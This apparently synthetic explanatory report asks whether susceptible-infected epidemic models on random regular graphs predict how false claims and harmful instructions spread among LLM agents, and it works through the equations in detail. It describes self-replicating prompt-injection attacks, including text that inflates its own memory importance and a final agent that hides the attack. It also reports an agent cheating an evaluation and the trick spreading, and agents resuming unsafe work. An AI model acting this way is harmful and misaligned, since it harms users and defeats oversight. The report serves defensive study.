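# Whether a susceptible-infected model on random regular graphs predicts how harmful instructions and false claims spread among LLM agents

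## The question and what would count as a prediction

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. Developers now build LLMs into agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and often let several agents read one another's output. An error or a malicious instruction that enters through one agent can then reappear in others. Epidemiologists use models to calculate this kind of spread. The simplest, the susceptible-infected (SI) model, divides a population into members who have caught something and members who still can, and is used to calculate how quickly the infected part grows. Researchers disagree about whether the SI model also predicts how harmful instructions and false claims spread among LLM agents. Part of the disagreement is about how the agents behave. The rest is about when an agent counts as infected, and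 how much the SI model must get right for its output to count as a prediction.

### Agents and the channels between them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an LLM agent by a loop in which the model plans a step towards its task, acts through tools such as code, files or web access, observes the outcome and plans again. Software around the model translates its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Whatever information an agent has at a given moment is therefore in its context, the material the model receives before it produces the next step.

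The operator writes the first part of that context, the system prompt, which sets out the agent's job and rules. The system prompt may also assign a persona, meaning a character or role, such as a cautious accountant or a talkative enthusiast. Agents with different personas can run on the same model. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) produced 32 personalities from one OpenAI model by describing each agent as high or low on five traits, including openness and extraversion.

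A multi-agent network consists of agents and the links between them. For Reid and colleagues, a link is any channel through which one agent's behaviour can come to depend on another's. Agents can send each other direct messages. They can also share a context, where several agents read the same running transcript, so a sentence from one reaches all of them. Or one agent can write a file that another opens later, perhaps with no indication of who wrote which part. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that assistants that cannot message one another can still pass harmful text along when their users exchange documents.

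Working systems mix these channels. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described a swarm of mathematics agents at Google DeepMind that had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of successful submissions. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation, and the trick spread first through the library and later through messages. At the companies Reid and colleagues consulted, few people had yet connected agents on purpose, and the agents mostly came into contact by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

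In an invented example of how an ordinary error spreads, a small firm runs five agents, for purchasing, warehousing, customer service, billing and reporting. A supplier emails to promise delivery on 14 May. The purchasing agent misreads the email and tells the warehouse and billing agents to expect the goods on 4 May. The warehouse agent enters 4 May in a shared calendar. The customer-service agent reads the calendar, promises a customer the goods for that date, and copies its reply to the billing agent. The billing agent has now received the wrong date twice, but it checks the supplier's email and puts 14 May on the invoice. The reporting agent has also read the calendar, but its weekly report is not due until Friday.

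Something close to this happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes it in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which it commissioned. One agent referred to a contact list that had never existed and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they tried to recover it even though humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. The organisers, quoted in the blog post *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, traced the error to OpenAI's o3 model and estimated that more than eight hours of work were lost.

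### When an agent counts as infected

In this report, the item is the claim or instruction whose spread is under study, and an exposure is an occasion on which an agent receives the item from an infected neighbour or from something that neighbour wrote. The number of infected agents depends on how infection is defined. Of the firm's five agents, the wrong date has infected all five if receiving it is enough, four if storing it without objection is enough, and three (purchasing, warehouse and customer service) if an agent must state it as true. An epidemic curve plots this number over time, so infection has to be defined before any curve is drawn. The definition also has to refer to something an observer can find in a record, because nobody can inspect what an LLM agent "believes" about a delivery.

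For false claims, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) assigns each agent a state using only its message trace. An agent is exposed if it has received the claim but has neither asserted it nor passed it on. It becomes infectious once it asserts the claim, uses it or retransmits it as true. An agent is corrected if it explicitly rejects the claim while the correcting evidence is still available to it. Under these rules, the reporting agent is exposed and the billing agent is corrected. The words "as true" matter because the billing agent's note about the discrepancy also contains the string "4 May", so a crude text search would count that agent as infectious.

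Some claims also change as agents pass them on. "4 May" may become "early May" and then "ahead of schedule". *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) uses an automated auditor that questions each agent's retelling of a news item and gives a graded score for how far the facts have drifted. A two-state model needs a cut-off to use this score, and a stricter cut-off makes the measured spread slower for the same messages.

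A harmful instruction calls for different evidence. Suppose a document tells any agent that reads it to send the firm's customer list to an outside address and to repeat the instruction in its next message. An agent may quote that text in a warning to its operator, which spreads the words without causing harm. It may also send the list but not repeat the instruction. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) argues that exposure is not enough and that the recipient must accept the plan and act on it. In the paper's experiments, an agent was told to continue another agent's half-finished unsafe work, and protected logs recorded which prohibited actions it carried out. Harmful wording and failed attempts did not count. Across four set-ups, agents caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of the tasks they took over in this way.

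Those percentages measure adoption. They don't measure how often an agent that has acted on an instruction also passes it to another agent, which an epidemic requires. From here on, an infected agent is one that has adopted the item, by asserting the claim or acting on the instruction, and passes it on. A susceptible agent has not adopted the item but still could.

### Two states on a network

The SI model has only two states, susceptible and infected. Agents are nodes in a network, links join agents that can expose one another, and an agent's degree is its number of links. In the version considered here, every agent has the same degree and the links are otherwise random, so the network is a random regular graph. The rate at which an infected agent infects a susceptible neighbour may depend on the neighbour's persona.

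The model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that infection is permanent, so an infected agent keeps exposing its neighbours until the run ends. The second is that each infected neighbour is an independent source of risk. If a single exposure infects an agent 25% of the time, two exposures infect it about 44% of the time, because the agent has a 75% chance of resisting each one and so about a 56% chance of resisting both. The number of uninfected neighbours has no effect, so an agent with two infected neighbours out of three faces the same risk as an agent with two out of thirty.

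The billing agent doesn't fit either assumption well. It has checked the date and rejected it, but the model has no state for rejection. The agent therefore still counts as susceptible, and the next mention of 4 May has the same chance of convincing it as the first. Its two exposures also weren't independent evidence, since both came from one misread email. Testing would have to show whether these mismatches make the predictions for a whole population wrong, since epidemiological models often work despite assumptions that are false of individual patients.

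### The epidemic analogy in 2024

In research on LLM agents, the comparison with disease first appeared in work on security. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, February 2024) reported an adversarial image that spread through as many as a million simulated agents chatting in random pairs. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) reported that plain text could also spread between agents. It built on prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a document or web page overrides what the user asked for. The paper added self-replication, in which the injected text also makes the agent copy it into its output, where the next agent reads it.

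Lee and Tiwari first tried the attack on chains of agents that began with a document reader, followed by agents such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. When every agent saw the complete message history, the attack could skip over an agent that failed to copy it. When agents saw only part of the history, from their predecessors, a single failure to copy broke the chain, and the success rate was about 20% lower. Under those conditions, an attack without self-replication rarely got beyond the second agent. In the scam and malware scenarios, the attack was designed so that the last agent acted on it without passing it on. That agent delivered the harmful content to the user and left out the copy to hide the attack.

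The second experiment looked more like an epidemic. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The number of infected agents rose steeply and then levelled off, following the S-shaped logistic curve that the SI model also produces. A town of 10 was fully infected by turn 4.7 and a town of 20 by turn 6.3, and larger towns needed fewer turns per agent.

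This result supports the analogy less than it seems to. Any agent in the town could meet any other, so the result does not show how an item spreads when it can only pass along the fixed links of a network. The S-shape also depended on how the agents' memory worked. At each step an agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest on importance, recency and relevance, and the attack text contained a line that raised its own importance score from an average of 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without that line, infected agents recovered, which the SI model does not allow, and the infection died out after three turns.

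### Three grades of success

A model of spread can succeed in a weak or a strong sense, and distinguishing the two clarifies much of the disagreement in later work.

The weakest achievement for a model is to describe a curve that has already been observed. Tian and colleagues did this by running the agents, counting the infected at each step, and choosing the rates that minimised the squared distance between the model's curve and the average curve of their simulations. A close fit shows that the model can produce the observed shape. It is modest evidence for the mechanism, because many processes begin slowly, speed up and then run out of new recipients, and a model with adjustable rates can imitate many of them. Tian and colleagues suggest that models of this kind could help to forecast spread, and they leave other language models to future research.

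In a forecast, the model's parameters are set before the outcome is known. They can be estimated from the first few rounds of a run and tested on the later rounds, or estimated by questioning single agents in isolation. The second method is hardly possible with human crowds, but researchers can send an LLM the same prompt as many times as they like. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents how many contacts they had and how many of those had shared a post, then asked whether they would share it too. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. From the answers they calculated how far each post would spread among 1,000 agents, and full simulations largely matched the calculations. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Baumann and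 Starnini note that agreement is expected under these conditions, provided the measurement records everything the agents respond to.

A forecast also needs a specific target. Whether an item takes off, how fast it spreads and how many agents it finally reaches are separate quantities, and a model may predict one correctly and another incorrectly. The SI model predicts that every agent ends up infected if every agent can be reached and no rate is zero, so its predicted speed and the shape of its curve are more informative tests than the final number infected.

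Transfer is the most demanding grade of prediction. It uses measurements from one setting to predict spread in another, with a new graph, a new item or a new language model. Baumann and Starnini could apply measurements from one graph to another if they had recorded how an agent's answer varied with its number of contacts. When they ignored that number, their calculation was inaccurate, especially on networks where agents had very unequal numbers of contacts. Transfer to new items was harder. When one of an agent's three contacts was sharing a post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time if it was about gun rights, but at most 23% of the time for each of three other political posts. A rate measured on one post could therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

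Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted their attack better than the stronger GPT-4o. The attack also tended to fail for different reasons. GPT-4o more often ignored the injected text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo more often did nothing or made a faulty copy. An observer could not have predicted from any single notion of a "better model" whether switching models would raise or lower the rate. Since operators replace their models every few months, a rate that holds for only one model soon stops being useful.

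Work from 2026 contains three views of the SI model. The first, based on simulations by Tian and colleagues, is that the model is good enough once it has two transmission rates, a low one for reticent personas and a high one for personas that share readily. Niu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues hold that a model must include correction and recovery, because an agent that drops an item also stops spreading it. Baumann and Starnini hold that exposures don't act independently, because an agent's response depends on how many of its neighbours have adopted the item and on how many neighbours it has. Memory and shared files complicate all three views. For example, a calendar entry exposes every agent that opens it, even long after the agent that wrote it has moved on to other work.

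## The SI model on a random regular graph and its mean-field equation

All three views start from the same random process but differ on which parts of it need replacing. The process can be solved by hand, but the usual solution contains an error that matters when each agent has only a few neighbours.

### The process in continuous time and in rounds

The network is a random k-regular graph, drawn uniformly at random from all networks of a given size in which every agent has exactly k neighbours (Fibich and Warman, 2024, *Explicit solutions of the SI and Bass models*). With 128 agents and five neighbours each, the network has 320 links, and the item can cross a link in either direction. At the start, a small fraction r of the agents, chosen at random, is infected. Often this is a single agent, called the seed.

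Each link from an infected to a susceptible agent transmits the item at rate τ, so the chance of transmission in a very short time δ is τδ. The rates of separate links add up, so a susceptible agent with m infected neighbours becomes infected at rate mτ. If τ is 0.2 per hour, an agent stays susceptible for an average of five hours with one infected neighbour and an hour and forty minutes with three.

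Simulations of LLM agents tend to run in rounds instead. In each round, every infected neighbour exposes the agent once, and each exposure succeeds with the adoption probability p. An agent with m infected neighbours resists all m exposures with probability (1 − p)^m, so it becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Taraskin and Pérez-Reche (2018) give both versions in *Bifurcations in synergistic epidemics on random regular graphs* and show that the formula for rounds reduces to mτ as the rounds become very short.

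The continuous-time and round-based versions agree over a single round if p = 1 − e^(−τ), with τ measured per round, so an adoption probability of 25% corresponds to a τ of about 0.29. Over several rounds they differ, because a newly infected agent can pass the item on at once in continuous time but has to wait for the next round in the round-based version. They differ most for items that agents nearly always adopt. If p is 1, the matching τ is infinite, and the whole network becomes infected instantly in continuous time, while in rounds the item still moves only one link at a time. A seed with five neighbours can reach 5 agents in the first round, 20 more in the second and 80 more in the third, so infecting a network of 128 agents takes at least four rounds.

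### The assumptions

The two formulas rest on a longer list of assumptions than their length suggests.

- Infection is permanent, and an infected agent can pass the item on from the moment it adopts it.
- Exposures act independently, even if the neighbours copied the item from one another.
- Links are fixed. No agent gains, loses or swaps a neighbour during the run.
- Susceptible agents have no memory. The tenth exposure has the same chance of success as the first.
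- Agents are identical. They all have k neighbours, and τ is the same for every sender and every receiver. Persona-dependent rates, the subject of the next section, relax this assumption.
- The initially infected agents are in random places.

The assumption about memory has large consequences. Suppose an agent has one infected neighbour and a 5% chance of adopting the item each round. After 15 rounds, the length of Tian and colleagues' runs, the chance that it has adopted the item is 54%. If the agent instead decided at the first exposure and never reconsidered, the chance would still be 5%.

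Early growth also depends on where the first infections are. Miller and Kiss (2014), in *Epidemic spread in networks*, give the example of an outbreak that starts in all the neighbours of a few chosen individuals. They expect it to grow more slowly at first, because several infected neighbours waste transmissions on the same target. An instruction planted in a document that only one team of agents reads would start in a similar way.

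The software in Tian and colleagues' simulation enforced two of these assumptions. In each round, it asked an uninfected agent to decide once for every infected neighbour, so a second infected neighbour added a separate chance of infection rather than making the message more persuasive. It also never let an infected agent recover. Even a close fit between an SI curve and those runs is therefore no evidence that LLM agents would treat exposures as independent or stay infected without these rules.

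### The mean-field equation

Tracking each agent separately requires a simulation. An equation for the infected fraction, E, is easier to work with, but deriving one requires an approximation.

New infections can occur only on mixed links, the links that join an infected agent to a susceptible one. If the network has L mixed links, new infections occur at a total rate of τL. So far this is exact. The trouble is that L depends on where the infected agents are as well as on how many there are. Homogeneous mixing gets around this. If infected agents are spread evenly through the network, then a fraction 1 − E of each infected agent's k neighbours is susceptible. There are NE infected agents in a network of N, so L = NkE(1 − E). Multiplying by τ and dividing by N gives the mean-field equation:

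dE/dt = kτE(1 − E)

Tian and colleagues obtain this equation from the same assumption before they split the agents into two groups. For approximations of this kind they refer to a textbook, *Mathematics of Epidemics on Networks* by Kiss, Miller and Simon (2017). The solution is the logistic curve:

E(t) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − r)/r)·e^(−kτt)]

While E is small, it grows in proportion to e^(kτt). Near the end, the susceptible fraction shrinks in proportion to e^(−kτt). The curve is therefore symmetrical about its midpoint, so E takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%.

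Taraskin and Pérez-Reche separate homogeneous mixing into two approximations, which helps locate the error. The first is that every agent has the same probability of being infected at a given time. This introduces little error on a large random regular graph, where nearly all agents have similar surroundings. The second is that the states of neighbouring agents are independent, which is false when infection spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

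### Why early growth is (k − 2)τ

Every infected agent except the seed caught the item from a neighbour, so at least one of its neighbours is already infected. Each neighbour it infects leaves it with fewer susceptible neighbours.

Early in an outbreak, the mean-field equation overestimates the number of mixed links, which join an infected agent to a susceptible one. Suppose that ten agents are infected in a very large network with k = 5. At this stage the paths of infection almost never meet again, so nine links join the ten agents to one another. The ten agents have 50 link ends, and the nine internal links use 18 of them, which leaves 32 mixed links. Under homogeneous mixing there would be almost 50. In general, n infected agents have (k − 2)n + 2 mixed links at this stage, compared with about kn under the mean-field equation.

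The same count gives the growth rate. When the item crosses a mixed link, that link stops being mixed and the newly infected agent adds k − 1 new mixed links, for a net gain of k − 2. Since each mixed link transmits at rate τ, the number of mixed links grows at rate (k − 2)τ, and so does the number of infected agents. With five neighbours, this rate is 3τ, compared with 5τ in the mean-field equation. Miller and Kiss's general formula for early growth on random networks reduces to (k − 2)τ when every agent has k neighbours and nobody recovers.

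The error is most obvious when k = 2. The network then consists of rings, and a single seed infects its ring in two directions. Each front advances at rate τ, so the item gains 2τ agents per unit of time and its spread is never exponential. The mean-field equation still gives exponential growth at rate 2τ. The missing links hardly matter when each agent has many neighbours. Fibich and Warman compared networks of different degrees while holding kτ constant, and found the exact and logistic curves nearly indistinguishable at k = 100. They also proved that on these infinite networks the logistic curve lies strictly above the exact one at all times after the start.

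### The edge-based solution

A better equation has to account for who could have infected whom. *Edge-Based Compartmental Modeling for Infectious Disease Spread Part I* (Miller, Slim and Volz, 2011) does this by following the state of a typical link (an "edge" in network theory) instead of a typical agent.

The derivation picks a random agent, the test agent, and assumes that it can receive the item but never pass it on. This doesn't affect when the test agent becomes infected, but it prevents the agent's neighbours from infecting one another through it, so on a network without short loops they can be treated as independent.

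Let θ be the probability that a given neighbour has not yet transmitted the item to the test agent, which is 1 at the start. The test agent is still susceptible if it was not infected at the start and none of its k neighbours has transmitted to it, so the susceptible fraction is S = (1 − r)θ^k.

A neighbour that has not transmitted is either still susceptible, or infected but yet to transmit. It is susceptible with probability (1 − r)θ^(k−1). The exponent is k − 1 because the test agent is one of the neighbour's own k neighbours and cannot infect it. Subtracting this from θ gives the probability that the neighbour is infected but has not transmitted. Such neighbours transmit at rate τ, and so

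dθ/dt = −τ[θ − (1 − r)θ^(k−1)]

For k greater than 2, the substitution v = θ^(−(k−2)) makes the equation linear, dv/dt = (k − 2)τ[v − (1 − r)], and its solution is v = (1 − r) + r·e^((k−2)τt). Converting back to S gives

S(t) = (1 − r)[(1 − r) + r·e^((k−2)τt)]^(−k/(k−2))

and the infected fraction is 1 − S(t).

The 2011 derivation applied to outbreaks that start from a negligible fraction of the population. Miller (2012), in *Epidemics on networks with large initial conditions or changing structure*, extended it to any starting fraction. With no recovery and every degree set to k, the 2012 equations reduce to the equation for θ above. Fibich and Warman derived an equivalent equation from the infection probabilities of individual nodes and proved that it is exact for infinitely large random regular graphs. Loops made the proof difficult. The number of loops of a given length grows exponentially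 with the length, but the effect of a single loop on an agent's chance of infection falls even faster, and the total effect vanishes as the network grows.

Simulations agree with the edge-based approach, although the published comparisons below include recovery. Miller and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 500,000 individuals with five contacts each. The edge-based curve matched the simulation, but the curve from the homogeneous-mixing model did not. Cocomello and Ramanan (2023), in *Exact description of limiting SIR and SEIR dynamics on locally tree-like graphs*, tested their large-population equations on networks of only 250 individuals with three contacts each, and the simulations stayed close to the predictions. They also proved that the mean-field equation always overestimates the size of an outbreak when infected individuals recover at a constant rate. Without recovery, both calculations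 end with everyone infected, so the mean-field equation instead overestimates how fast the infection spreads.

A network of 128 agents is small enough for loops to have some effect. Fibich and Warman quote a formula for large graphs in which an agent with k neighbours lies on about (k − 1)^L/(2N) loops of length L, where N is the number of agents. With five neighbours and 128 agents, the average agent lies on about 0.25 triangles and one four-link loop. Since three agents share each triangle and four share each four-link loop, the whole network contains only about 11 triangles and 32 four-link loops. Loops bring different branches of the outbreak back to the same agents and waste some transmissions, so real spread is likely to be a little slower than the edge-based curve. The section on clustered ties covers networks with many more triangles.

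### Five neighbours, 128 agents and one seed

The network in Tian and colleagues' simulation had 128 agents with five neighbours each, and every run began with one seed, so r = 1/128. If all the agents shared a single rate τ, the two solutions would give these times:

| Infected fraction | Mean-field time | Edge-based time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53/τ | 0.72/τ | 1.36 |
| 50% | 0.97/τ | 1.40/τ | 1.44 |
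| 90% | 1.41/τ | 1.98/τ | 1.41 |

If τ were 0.1 per minute, half the agents would be infected after 9.7 minutes according to the mean-field equation and after 14 minutes according to the edge-based one. An operator who relied on the mean-field equation would underestimate the time available to shut down a channel by about four minutes.

The ratio is nearly the same in every row, so a logistic curve can fit the data well even with the wrong τ. Suppose the real outbreak follows the edge-based curve, and a researcher fits a logistic curve to it by adjusting τ. Lowering τ by about 30% stretches the logistic curve in time by a factor of 1.43, which is close to that ratio, and the two curves then never differ by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The fit looks excellent, but the fitted τ is too low to be the rate at which the item crosses a link. If the true rate were 0.30, the estimate would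 be about 0.21.

This is harmless when the fitted rate is used only to describe the network it came from, but not when it is applied to another network, because the size of the error depends on k. For example, with the rate fitted at five neighbours, the mean-field equation for 128 agents with three neighbours each predicts that half the agents will be infected at time 2.3/τ, where τ is the true rate. The edge-based answer is 3.5/τ. With 20 neighbours, the prediction is too late, at 0.35/τ instead of 0.26/τ.

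In principle, the problem could be detected from the shape of the curve. In the edge-based model, the infected fraction initially grows at rate (k − 2)τ, while the susceptible fraction eventually shrinks at rate kτ, because all the neighbours of the last susceptible agents are infected. With five neighbours, infection takes 0.68/τ to go from 10% to 50% but only 0.58/τ to go from 50% to 90%, whereas these two times are equal on the logistic curve. In a population with mixed personas, however, agents that are slow to adopt lengthen the later part of the rise, which can cancel or reverse the difference.

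### The random delay after a single seed

A run that starts from one infected agent depends heavily on chance, unlike the smooth solutions above. With five neighbours per agent and n infected agents, there are 3n + 2 mixed links, so the average wait for the next infection is 1/((3n + 2)τ). The first wait averages 0.20/τ, the second 0.13/τ and the third 0.09/τ. Each wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so most of the variation between runs arises in the first few infections, when the waits are longest.

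Barbour and Reinert (2013) proved in *Approximating the epidemic curve* that, for a broad class of epidemic models, an outbreak that takes off goes through a random early phase and then follows an almost fixed curve. The randomness of the early phase determines when the curve begins but has almost no effect on its shape.

Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, give a formula for the shift. If λ is the early growth rate, the number of infected agents in a given run settles down to W·e^(λt), where W is a random number that the first few events largely determine. Compared with the deterministic curve, the run is ahead by

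(log W − log E[W]) / λ

where E[W] is the average of W over all runs, and a negative value means that the run is late. On a random regular graph λ is (k − 2)τ, so with five neighbours a run whose W is half the average is late by 0.23/τ. For a large network with five neighbours, the distribution of W can be worked out exactly. The shift has a standard deviation of about 0.30/τ, and the average run is about 0.11/τ late. Two runs with the same agents, the same item and the same τ can easily reach the halfway point at 1.2/τ and 1.8/τ.

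This delay persists in larger networks. Morris and colleagues simulated an epidemic with recovery in a population of a million, starting from one infected individual, and the date of the peak still varied noticeably from run to run.

The delay also affects the fitted rate. Tian and colleagues fitted their equation to a curve averaged over many runs. When some runs rise early and others late, the average rises more gently than a typical run, so the fitted rate also reflects the variation in delay. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring time in each simulation from the point when 1% of the population had been infected. In a network of 128 agents, 1% is barely more than the seed, so time would have to be measured from a later point, perhaps the thirteenth infection.

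A second source of scatter, unlike the first, shrinks as the network grows. Even after the early phase, chance decides which agents adopt next and how many susceptible neighbours they have. One agent is 0.8% of a network of 128 but 0.01% of a network of 10,000, so these chance differences average out in the larger network and remain visible in the smaller one. Miller compared the final outbreak sizes predicted by his equations with simulations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 individuals. The predictions were good even for 100, and the results clustered more closely around them as the population grew. He used larger populations to test the course of the epidemic over time, because noise affects the course more than it affects the final size.

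### No threshold, and everyone infected

In models with recovery, an item dies out if agents drop it faster than they pass it on. The SI model has no such threshold, because infected agents never recover and so eventually transmit across each of their links, however small τ is. Miller and colleagues give the reproduction number for a k-regular network as k − 1 times the chance that an infected agent transmits across a link before it recovers. Without recovery that chance is 1, so the reproduction number is k − 1 for every value of τ. Halving τ doubles the time an outbreak takes without otherwise changing it.

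An outbreak in the SI model cannot die out after one or two infections, as many real outbreaks do, because the seed never recovers and keeps exposing its neighbours until they adopt the item. Tian and colleagues find the corresponding result in their equations. The state with no infected agents is unstable, so any infection leads away from it, and the state with every agent infected is stable.

Full infection requires that every agent can be reached. A large random regular graph with three or more neighbours per agent is almost certainly connected, so it meets this condition. When links are instead placed independently at random, some agents have none, and Fibich and Warman show that the final infected fraction then stays below one.

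The end state is hard to test in a short experiment, because a slow rise in infections and a permanent plateau look the same over 15 rounds. Tian and colleagues' simulation also had a rule that is not in their equations. Once all of an agent's neighbours had received the news, the program never again asked that agent whether it would share it, so an uninfected agent could stay uninfected however long the run continued.

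## The view that two persona-dependent rates are enough

With a single transmission rate, the mean-field equation treats every agent alike. Personas make agents differ, since an agent told that it is curious and sociable may pass on a story that a withdrawn one would ignore. To allow for this, Tian, Mohler and colleagues propose sorting the agents into two groups, each with its own rate, and leaving the rest of the SI model unchanged. In their simulations, the two-rate equation followed the infected fraction more closely than a model with 33 parameters did.

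### The simulation

All 128 agents used gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, an OpenAI model from November 2023. Their 32 personas were based on the Big Five personality traits, a standard set in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

*Modeling and Learning Dynamics of Online–Offline Social Systems on Networks* (Tian, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses ten reports of real events in the Philippines between 2021 and 2024, taken from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. One describes how, in March 2022, almost 1,500 people whom the military identified as former leaders of the NPA, a communist rebel group, demonstrated against the group's atrocities. Others describe violent events. The agents decided whether to forward a report based on their traits and its content. There were five runs of 15 rounds for each report.

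Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set a precedent for the model and the Big Five prompts in *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*. Their simulations used fake political news stories and about 300 agents with an average of 12 neighbours. To isolate the effect of a trait, they set it high or low for every agent and assigned the other four at random. High openness and high extraversion made agents significantly more likely to forward a story.

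Tian and colleagues found that the same two traits mattered most, although their stories were real and their networks sparser. This is some evidence that the effect of personas does not depend on one set of stories. However, the prompts may have encouraged the effect. In their system prompt, Li and colleagues described low openness as being closed-minded and low extraversion as social withdrawal. They then asked the agent to decide "based on your personality", which is a fairly direct instruction to an agent with those traits to keep a story to itself.

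### From 32 personas to two rates

Tian and colleagues divided the personas into two groups by how often agents with each persona chose to share. The average sharing rate was 0.0533 in one group, called reluctant here, and 0.8154 in the other, called receptive. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of sharing, openness had the largest coefficient at 7.6, followed by extraversion at 2.5 and agreeableness at 1.6. Conscientiousness had no detectable effect.

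Let U₁ and U₂ be the susceptible reluctant and susceptible receptive agents, each as a fraction of the whole network, and let E be the infected fraction, so that U₁ + U₂ + E = 1. Under homogeneous mixing, a susceptible agent has kE infected neighbours on average. The equations are then

dU₁/dt = −kτ₁U₁E

dU₂/dt = −kτ₂U₂E

dE/dt = k(τ₁U₁ + τ₂U₂)E

Only the receiver's persona affects the rate of spread in this model. Once a reluctant agent has adopted the item, it exposes its neighbours as effectively as a receptive one.

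Dividing the first equation by U₁ turns its left side into the rate of change of log U₁ and leaves −kτ₁E on the right. The second equation works the same way, and integrating both gives

U_i(t) = U_i(0)·exp(−kτ_i·Λ(t))

where Λ(t) is the integral of E from the start of the run to time t. It measures the accumulated infected fraction, so a network that stays half infected for two rounds adds 1 to Λ. An agent that remains susceptible has received about kΛ exposures by then. Substituting the solutions into E = 1 − U₁ − U₂ leaves a single equation to solve numerically:

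dΛ/dt = 1 − U₁(0)·exp(−kτ₁Λ) − U₂(0)·exp(−kτ₂Λ)

### A fast rise and a slow tail

The fitted rates were τ₁ = 0.01269 for the reluctant group and τ₂ = 0.28520 for the receptive group. Both groups experience the same Λ, so eliminating it shows how far one group has got when the other reaches a given point:

U₁/U₁(0) = [U₂/U₂(0)]^(τ₁/τ₂)

The exponent is 0.0445. When 95% of the receptive group has adopted the item, the share of the reluctant group still susceptible is 0.05 raised to the power 0.0445, or 0.875, so about 12% of that group has adopted it. That percentage is 3% when half the receptive group has adopted the item and 19% when 99% has. These percentages don't depend on the relative sizes of the groups or on how quickly the outbreak began.

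The reluctant group then takes a long time to catch up. Half of it has adopted only when Λ reaches 10.9, and Λ grows by at most 1 per round because E cannot exceed 1. Even if every other agent were infected from the start, it would take 11 rounds for half the group to adopt and 47 rounds for 95% to adopt. At the end of a 15-round run, the equation predicts that at least 39% of the group will still be susceptible.

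Suppose three quarters of the agents are receptive and a single agent is infected at the start. With the fitted rates, 95% of the receptive group is infected by about round 7, when 75% of the whole network is infected. Over the next eight rounds, the network total rises only to 86%. A model with a single rate matched to the early growth would predict that more than 90% of the network is infected by round 7 and nearly all of it by round 10.

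Tian and colleagues' average curve had this lopsided shape. It rose steeply and then flattened between 0.8 and 0.9, which the symmetrical logistic curve fits poorly. The two-rate equation explains the flattening without recovery or immunity, because the item has already reached the receptive agents. This is the best argument for the second rate. But the software also stopped asking agents whose neighbours had all received the news, which would flatten the curve too, so the low value of τ₁ may partly reflect this rule rather than the personas' reluctance.

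### How closely the equation fits

Tian and colleagues measured fit by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between a model's curve and the observed one. An RMSE of 0.01 is one percentage point of the network, or about 1.3 of its 128 agents. They compared the two-rate equation with a logistic model of the probability that an agent shares at a single exposure, which had one weight for each of the 32 personas and one for the event's severity. They then simulated the spread from those probabilities. They also tried a simplified version with one weight for each of the two groups and one for severity.

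| Model | Fitted to | All events | Peaceful events | Violent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rate equation | Infection curves | 0.0223 | 0.0098 | 0.0374 |
| Logistic model, 33 parameters | Individual decisions | 0.0414 | 0.0367 | 0.0641 |
| Logistic model, 3 parameters | Individual decisions | 0.1387 | 0.0856 | 0.2070 |

For all events together, the two-rate equation was off by about three agents and the 33-parameter model by about five. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They chose the two rates to minimise the squared error of the curve, which is also the quantity in the table, but they chose the logistic weights to make the agents' individual decisions as probable as possible, without fitting the curve directly. Small errors in the predicted probabilities of those decisions can grow as infected agents infect others, and the fitting procedure doesn't correct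 for this.

Comparison with the three-parameter model suggests how much the fitting target matters. That model uses the same two groups as the two-rate equation and adds a parameter for severity, but its error is six times as large. Sorting the personas into two groups was therefore not enough to reproduce the curve from individual decisions. The two rates also had to be fitted to the curve, and the fitted values were well below the groups' average sharing rates, a gap discussed in the section on whether a fitted rate describes the agent.

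A reader interested in forecasting may find the 33-parameter model's error of 0.0414 more impressive. The model's weights came from single decisions, yet it predicted the shape of the whole outbreak to within about four percentage points.

The two-rate equation was much more accurate for peaceful events than for violent ones. Agents shared peaceful news more readily, but the equation has no term for severity, so it uses the same two rates for both. Even so, an error of 0.0374 amounts to only about five agents. In the regression on single traits, the effect of severity was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

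The errors are also proportionally larger for the reluctant group. The RMSE was 0.0072 for that group and 0.0236 for the receptive one, but few reluctant agents adopted anything. As a share of the average observed level, the error was 17% for the reluctant group and 4% for the receptive group. An operator who had deliberately made the agents with access to payments cautious would care most about the reluctant group's curve.

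### Description or prediction

Tian and colleagues call the data behind the two rates training data, but they report no separate error for runs kept out of the fit. Their figure of 0.0223 is therefore best read as measuring how well the equation fits curves it was adjusted to. With only two adjustable rates, the equation is unlikely to have overfit random details of those curves. A more serious risk is that the rates would be wrong for an eleventh news report, and only a test on a report left out of the fit could reveal that.

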